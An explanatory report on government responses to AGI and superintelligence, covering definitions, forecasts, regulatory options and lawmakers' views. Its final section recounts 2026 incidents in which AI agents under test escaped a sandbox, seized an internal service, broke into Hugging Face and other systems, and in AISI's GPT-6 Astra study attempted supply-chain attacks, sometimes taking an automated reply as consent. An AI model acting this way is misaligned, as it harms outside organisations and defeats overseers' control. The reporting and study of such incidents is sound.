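# How governments respond to the prospect of AGI and superintelligence, and what mandatory safeguards would require

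## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what governments can require of developers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work people can do. Superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best people at almost all of that work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies say they are trying to build such systems, and many researchers warn that people could lose control of them. Governments' possible responses range from asking the companies for promises to banning the work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn them into law.

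### The terms, and where people disagree about them

AGI has no agreed definition. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term for AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and admit they mean nothing more precise. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers a scale, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can do the mental tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" can also produce exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg would consider minimal AGI achieved only after a system had passed tests of all the typical tasks and teams with full access to it had searched for months without finding a weak point.

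Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the same company and runs it, reserves the term AGI for systems that match the most capable humans. Gary Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes January 2026 remarks in which Hassabis said AGI must have every human cognitive capability, including the ability to devise a theory of physics as Einstein did, as well as physical skill. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's Claude model published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That falls short of Hassabis's standard, which requires more than solving a problem someone else posed, because Riemann made the conjecture in 1859.

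The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the definition that is easiest to check. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

These differences matter to anyone drafting a law. Legg expects three to six years between minimal and full AGI, so a duty that starts "at AGI" could start years earlier or later depending on which definition the law uses.

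The meaning of "superintelligence" varies just as much. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, which is close to the usual sense. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also applies the word to a system that can only automate AI research. The US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind since September 2026, and the bills to ban superintelligence contain their own statutory definition. The size of the gap between people and machines matters especially for government. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a legislature can delegate power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank and take the power back. A body that cannot follow what its agent is doing can no longer oversee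 it in this way.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Because the frontier moves, laws need a more fixed test for which models they cover. Many proposals use a compute threshold, which covers a model if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The alternative is a capability threshold, which depends on what the model can do. Training compute is easier to measure, but it is becoming a worse guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing when the model is used.

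Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very hard or impossible. Bengio and colleagues separately list a passive form, in which people gradually lose control because they come to rely so heavily on AI for important decisions. In everyday argument, people use the phrase more broadly. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi complained that some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment.

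Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own more capable successors, and it is "full" when no human takes part. People mean different things by this term too. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that it can refer to AI that merely makes human researchers more productive, which has been happening for some time. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, tries to separate the cases in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. He objects to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a danger, but supports laws to keep humans in practical control of AI development.

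### Training, internal use and release

Rules can apply to a model during training, internal deployment or release. Training begins with pre-training, in which developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, before or without its release. Release makes the model available to outsiders, either through a website or programming interface that the company controls or by publishing the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. No authority can recall weights once people have copied them.

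Product law usually begins at release, which may be too late for frontier models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and published the results on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind the company's faster progress were unreleased. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, and staff using the most capable rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. Humans still directed the work. A law that applied only at release would not have covered any of these models while Anthropic was using them to build the next ones. In February, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the automation of AI research would take place almost entirely out of public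 view.

### How near the prospect is

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from AI. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, used these findings to update its timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

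The forecasters predict when two milestones will arrive. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. All the forecasters now think this will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they put its chance of arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

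Legg and Hassabis also now expect AGI sooner. In late November 2026 Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported. In October Hassabis predicted AGI in two to three years, down from five to ten in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Ministers should know this when they consider his forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

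Such forecasts move in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back the group's median date for full automation of coding by about three to five years, mainly because the group had improved its modelling. Eleven months later the group moved its dates sharply earlier.

Many informed people don't accept the short timelines. Karthik Tadepalli replied on 22 November 2026, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything may depend on things outside the laboratory, such as data from other fields, and METR's findings don't address that step. This seems right, and that step is the weakest part of the AI Futures argument.

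Tadepalli also questions how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Anthropic has probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments. And if AI made each of them seven times faster, the figure he earlier used to explain the acceleration, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. Asked a similar question, OpenAI's researchers estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount rather than go back to an older model, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The speed-up compared with having no AI at all is likely higher.

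*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) uses data from inside the companies. On real research work, AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because the benchmarks use the times of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full tenfold difference still leaves the benchmark estimates three to four times as long.

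The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it in 2050. The survey used the strict definition above and required a majority of the panel to agree that a system met it, which pushes the date back. The experts also seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Their median forecast for the longest software task AI could do with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey closed.

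The evidence makes it a serious possibility that AI will be able to take over AI research by the end of 2028. Superintelligence in 2027 is less likely. Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates for policymakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### What a government can require

The forms of government action below run in rising order of force.

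| Form of action | What the government does | What the developer may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pledge | Asks for a promise | Break or rewrite the promise without legal penalty |
| Duty to disclose | Makes the developer report its plans, test results or accidents | Build and release whatever it has reported |
| Compulsory testing | Makes the developer test the model, or admit outsiders who will | Go ahead after a bad result |
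| Power to block | Gives an authority the right to stop training, internal use or release | Go ahead until the authority objects |
| Approval before development | Forbids the work until an authority consents | Start once it has consent |
| Prohibition | Forbids the work outright | Build what falls outside the ban |

Safety pledges are already common. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Many pledges take an "if-then" form, in which the company promises to take a certain precaution if a model reaches a certain capability. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety.

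METR's study of Anthropic illustrates how far voluntary openness goes. The company gave the researchers access and let them reach their own conclusions, but it kept the right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator bound to secrecy. A legal duty could require disclosure only to such a regulator.

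Disclosure also has limits. Ball notes that Anthropic, in a filing ahead of its planned share offering, said it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Investors therefore learned that the company was close to one of its own danger thresholds, but the filing exists to protect investors and gave no safety authority any power to act. Compulsory testing could miss a dangerous capability because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

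The largest step in the table is from a power to block to approval before development, because it moves the burden of proof from the authority to the developer. An authority with a power to block must find the danger itself in time to act, whereas under an approval system the developer must show that the model is safe enough. Developers typically do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Either system works better with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In countries with a federal system, a federal law can also override state laws on the same matter, which is called pre-emption, so it can remove rules as well as add them.

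A ban is stricter than a reporting duty, but a ban on one narrow practice may burden fewer companies than a reporting duty that covers the whole industry. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence is close, argued in September 2026 that full recursive self-improvement is a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

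### How to tell whether a government takes the prospect seriously

Four observable signs are a better measure of a government's response to AGI and superintelligence than its speeches: stated belief, expert staff and budget, legal duties, and the power to stop developers.

Stated belief means that ministers or agencies say on the record that AGI or superintelligence may come and that people could lose control of it. Such a statement requires almost nothing of a government, and it counts for more in a budget or a defence plan than in an interview.

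A government's expert staff and budget indicate whether it could check a company's account for itself. METR's researchers needed 11 weeks, internal data and interviews with staff, and were still significantly uncertain. A ministry with no one who could do such work has to rely on what the developer says. The relevant measures are the number of technically trained staff, their funding, and their right of access to unreleased models.

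Legal duties matter when they bind the companies that build frontier models, carry a penalty, and cover internal deployment as well as release. A power to stop a developer needs a named authority, grounds for acting, and a procedure fast enough to keep up with model development. Anthropic finished three models in about four months in 2026, so an order that takes a year to issue would come after several newer models were finished.

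A government doesn't need to believe in short timelines to do any of this. One that finds Naam's figures convincing can still pay people to check every few months whether they hold, and Narayanan proposes a target for regulation even though he expects no intelligence explosion. A government that scores low on duties and powers may have studied the matter and decided that early rules would do more harm than good. In that case there should be a record of the study, such as a published assessment in which its own experts give reasons and say what evidence would change the decision.

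## What lawmakers know and believe about superintelligence

By 2021 several technology companies were saying openly that they were trying to build AGI, yet governments treated them much like any other AI business. Officials may have thought the claim was marketing. Technology companies make many grand promises, including colonies on Mars and private currencies to replace the state's, and officials usually lose little by ignoring them. People who fear superintelligence still complain that governments don't take it seriously, while other critics say officials believe too much of what they hear about AGI and so neglect the harms AI already causes.

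The evidence for judging between them is thin. Most of it comes from campaigners, small surveys and politicians' public remarks.

### British parliamentarians

The most detailed account of what legislators know comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its staff brief legislators in private and then ask them to sign a public statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, May 2025) describes meetings she had held since late 2024 with members of both houses of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Around 80–85% of the members were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through using ChatGPT for basic tasks such as drafting a speech. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Few of the staff knew much more about AI than the members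 did, and one thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian who had just heard about the risks replied that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk.

The 80–85% figure appears to be based on García Martínez's own judgement in the meetings, but an earlier poll is broadly consistent with it. YouGov surveyed MPs in June 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, although 44% were optimistic about it.

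*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, reports 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. Many of those briefed were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to.

The statement opens with the point that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signatories also affirm that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers briefed had signed, although staffers and MPs who saw the draft had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by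 lgonza and a co-author, there were 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, and about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

Both authors disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The number of signatories is still fairly reliable, because signing is public and Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 backers in July. The signing rate is a poor guide to what parliamentarians in general think. Those who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who don't, and ControlAI at first sought out members with a known interest in AI. The rise from a third to nearly half can't be attributed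 to better arguments alone, because later signatories could see that trusted colleagues had already signed, and the two rates may not count the same people. A rate of 48.5% over about 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so many backers apparently signed without a briefing.

The Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 7% of the 650 MPs had signed. Signing does not commit anyone to a date or probability for superintelligence, so an MP who expects it in 2080 could sign in good conscience.

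Some signatories have gone much further. Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the advent of superintelligence is the most pressing issue facing humanity (Hansard, 2026). He thanked ControlAI for its help with the speech, so his words are better evidence of the campaign's reach than of what peers think unprompted. In the same speech he quoted Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, who has no such tie to ControlAI and had warned a few weeks earlier of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, would be catastrophic. His stated concern went further than that of most of the parliamentarians ControlAI was briefing at the time.

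ControlAI has also used this method abroad. Andrea (2026), reporting for the group, gives a total of 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. ControlAI claims on its website that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. García Martínez's account makes that plausible for Britain in 2024 and 2025, but it is hard to believe of the US Congress after September 2026.

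### Washington, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, a contributor to TIME wrote that policymakers in Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a vague metaphor. This was one writer's impression, in an article urging them to reconsider, and there were clear exceptions. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said that AGI was "very far from science fiction" and cited predictions that it was one to three years away. A bipartisan Senate roadmap on AI from the same Congress, available from Senator Schumer's office, also mentions doomsday scenarios, at the end of a list that starts with jobs and existing law.

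Congressional staff often lacked more basic knowledge. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met with congressional offices in December 2024. At least five of them, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later, the advocate met a member of the House who didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model works.

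The best-known report of lawmakers' views from 2025 is second-hand. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book warning against superintelligence, cites an unnamed AI policy adviser. As of June that year, the adviser thought that Congress, with some important exceptions, generally did not seem to believe the companies' claims that they were working on superintelligence. The campaigners who run the site add that politicians who talk of winning the AI race may mean a race to build better chatbots.

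*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, collects statements about superintelligence that politicians from both parties made in the summer of 2025. One called it one of the largest existential threats of the day. Another feared that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control". A third was more careful, noting that some experts expect AGI within a few years while others think it is decades away or impossible. The site's editors wanted to show that officials were starting to take the threat seriously, so the collection doesn't show how many lawmakers disagreed or had no view.

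By April 2026, existential fears about AI came up even in meetings about its everyday uses. They arose at a House subcommittee roundtable described in the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), where one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and another asked about pornographic images made from a person's likeness.

The large change came in September. OpenAI had already disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. On September 8th Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that within days dozens of members of Congress, mostly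 Democrats but with a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, wrote to OpenAI about "AI models going rogue", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

These members feared different things. Bernie Sanders spoke of superintelligence itself and wanted to ban it. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was preparing a bill on nuclear and biological threats that AI might enable. That is a fear of people misusing AI, and it doesn't require believing in AGI. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped to make progress on that bill and said on television that "this is scary stuff". But he had also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that warn of AI catastrophe, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress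 Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. It would be a mistake to count him among those who believe a loss of control is coming.

Some members were unpersuaded. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This Democrat still supported a special committee on AI, because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race with China, and President Trump largely rejected the alarm, as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported. Johnson was objecting to the remedy, so his comment is little indication of whether he thinks superintelligence is near.

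Members made all these statements within two months of an election, when they risked little by expressing alarm. The statements show that by September 2026 a member could talk about human extinction from AI without embarrassment, but not how many of the 535 members think it likely.

### What officials say in surveys

Anonymous answers avoid part of that problem. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. 87% had worked or were working for the US government, and the median respondent had done so for ten years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the institute's head as saying that the respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and people from the legislative branch.

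In *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), 63% of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the 33% as the share of respondents who expected loss of control, whereas the full report gives it as the median probability estimate.

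The survey closed before the OpenAI breach became public, so the breach can't explain the answers. The survey's funding and sample matter more for interpreting them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, paid for the survey. More than 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are a good sample of the officials who write threat assessments, but not of officials in general. They also expect AGI far earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute panel, whose median date is 2050. The panel's strict definition of AGI probably explains only part of the gap.

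*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of officials with no special knowledge of AI. It covered 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Officials also became more pessimistic about the effects of AI up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Yet 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, so some evidently supported regulation without feeling that they understood AI.

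### African governments

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two rich countries. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers Africa. It examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full and graded it by hand on criteria including its emphasis on development and its attention to safety.

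All thirteen strategies scored high on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, and six scored low on it. The risks governments discussed were overwhelmingly near-term ones, such as disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the dominant mood when he said that his country's slumber worried him more than AI.

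The study measures belief about superintelligence only indirectly. Its category of "structural" risk covers the concentration of power and dependence on foreign technology as well as AI systems with goals of their own, and a government may believe in a danger and still leave it out of a development strategy. A state that is short of electricity and clinics and hosts no frontier developer also has little reason to write rules for training frontier models. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this argument, but reply that rules and infrastructure are hard to change once in place and that other countries are now settling them without much African input. They also point out that the governments studied are the continent's most engaged, since most African states have no AI strategy.

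### The complaint that officials believe too much

The technology writer Eryk Salvaggio, the AI Now Institute (a research group critical of the industry) and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that officials take AGI claims too seriously and so neglect present harms. There are good reasons to think so. The companies that predict AGI also sell AI, and officials can't test forecasts about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Faulty algorithms have already denied people jobs and benefits, but these harms look trivial beside predictions of human extinction or the end of disease. An MP has only three to five staff, so the time they spend on superintelligence leaves less for other issues. Officials who are convinced that AGI will decide which country leads the world also have a motive to exempt its developers from ordinary rules.

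Some of the security practitioners described the same weakness from the inside. One called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another warned that policymakers who rely too heavily on industry's claims let companies shape policy for profit. The group as a whole expects AGI much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does, which is at least consistent with these worries.

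The evidence is much weaker for the second half of the complaint, that attention to AGI displaces attention to present harms. The same practitioners most often named deliberate misuse by adversaries among their top three threats (72%), followed by automated disinformation (51%), while 39% chose the gradual surrender of human agency to AI. The House roundtable covered both deepfakes and destruction. In the local officials' survey, support for regulating AI rose as public warnings of extinction became more prominent, and majorities favoured stricter data privacy rules (80%) and audits of hiring software for bias (52%). None of this rules out some displacement. But African governments say almost nothing about AGI and still pay only patchy attention to present harms, so something else must be displacing that attention there, most likely the hope of growth.

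Whether lawmakers are too dismissive of superintelligence or too credulous about it depends on the place and the year. Weak but consistent testimony suggests that lawmakers in Washington were dismissive in 2024 and the first half of 2025. By September 2026, a sizeable minority of Congress no longer was. British parliamentarians between 2023 and 2025 were mostly uninformed rather than dismissive or credulous, and the signatures suggest that a lack of information is easier to correct. African officials have barely taken up the question.

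The critics' charge best fits the US defence department. Its AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The officials who wrote this had heard the warning that AI may not do what people want, and decided to go faster anyway.

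## The 2026 breaches by AI agents and the law's response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. The agents were looking for the answers to a security test, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. Other developers' models turned out to have done similar things, and by November two American states and a non-profit had taken OpenAI to court.

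### How the agents reached Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the trouble began in May. Some training tasks were unintentionally impossible because they required files that the agents couldn't reach. Agents began leaving one another requests for files on an internal software service, and the requests grew into a message board. The table shows what happened next, according to OpenAI.

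| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Reached the internet from an environment meant to block it | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
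| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover, took the service offline, tightened access and resumed cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice the outside breach |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | Followed up an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and made it public |
| 23–25 July | | Shut down the family of research models and stopped training the one mainly responsible |

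The staff who handled the June alert had already worked out that agents under test were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the message board's significance at the time.

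A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part. Both ran without the filters that customers' versions have, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full capabilities.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

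Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, after an alert about OpenAI's own network, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Published figures for the size of the breach differ because they measure different things. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief from 40 experts convened by the UN General Assembly, covers everything from May to July. It counts around 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. California says in its complaint against OpenAI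 that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. OpenAI's narrower dates of 11–13 July cover only the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems.

### Other targets and other developers

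During the same incident, OpenAI's agents used exposed login details to enter four accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. In late September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. According to California's complaint, the access to Australian government sites occurred in June.

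In July Anthropic disclosed a different kind of case, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cyber tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that an outside tester's environment had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet. OpenAI described a similar mistake at Irregular, a testing firm. The fictional target in that test happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model attacked the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

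Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" misleadingly anthropomorphizes AI agents and hides more important issues. That seems right for the Irregular case, because people left the connection open and the model misidentified its target. The objection fits the Hugging Face breach less well, because the agents there worked around a barrier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own from 25 to 28 July. Its technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, counts 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on a code-sharing site and approached the maintainer of an outside project as part of a supply-chain attack, which slips harmful code into software that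 others rely on. These attempts failed. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI next built a simulation to find out how often models behave this way. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) drew on the summer's incidents, including one in which, according to an August press report, a Meta model hacked another company during testing. The researchers examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September.

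Other language models simulated the network and the outside developers, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity, to observe the model's own behaviour. A typical run began with a hard security challenge, a list of addresses the model was allowed to attack, and a record of earlier failed attempts. Internet access appeared to be on by accident.

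Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project, the most severe stage, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. AISI's count includes runs in which the simulated maintainer blocked the code, although Help Net Security calls these completed attacks. The rates don't show how often Astra would attack in ordinary use, because AISI designed the scenarios to draw out the behaviour and OpenAI's filters would probably have stopped much of it. The rates are minimums within the test, because some runs used up their budget while the model was still trying.

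AISI tested clearer instructions in the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks, adding a line that said anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most severe kind of attack fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depends on ambiguity that a careful tester can remove, although a clear prohibition did not prevent every attack.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as consent, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. The reply is easy to read as a yes, so these runs are weaker evidence of disobedience than those in which Astra attacked without asking. Astra often remarked on signs that its surroundings were simulated, which may explain some of the attacks.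 AISI still found the results concerning, partly because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

### What the law required and what the courts may do

No American law required OpenAI to get anyone's consent before running its tests, and in the summer of 2026 no American agency had a standing power to stop them. The duty to report was less clear. California and the European Union require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents, but whether a break-in by an unreleased model during testing counts depends on each law's definitions.

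In practice the companies mostly decided whom to tell. OpenAI reported the flaw in the software service to its maker on 6 July, as is customary in the security industry, and told Hugging Face about its agents' likely role on 20 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had gone to law enforcement. Two AI-generated entries in the OECD's incident monitor mention official activity: the FBI's involvement (*OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, 2026) and an investigation by Alabama (*Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, 2026).

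The breach also prompted bills in Congress, but the lawsuits rely on laws written for other purposes. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. It argues that a developer can't escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that OpenAI is contesting the case and points to steps it has taken since the breach, including slowing development and holding back a model from release.

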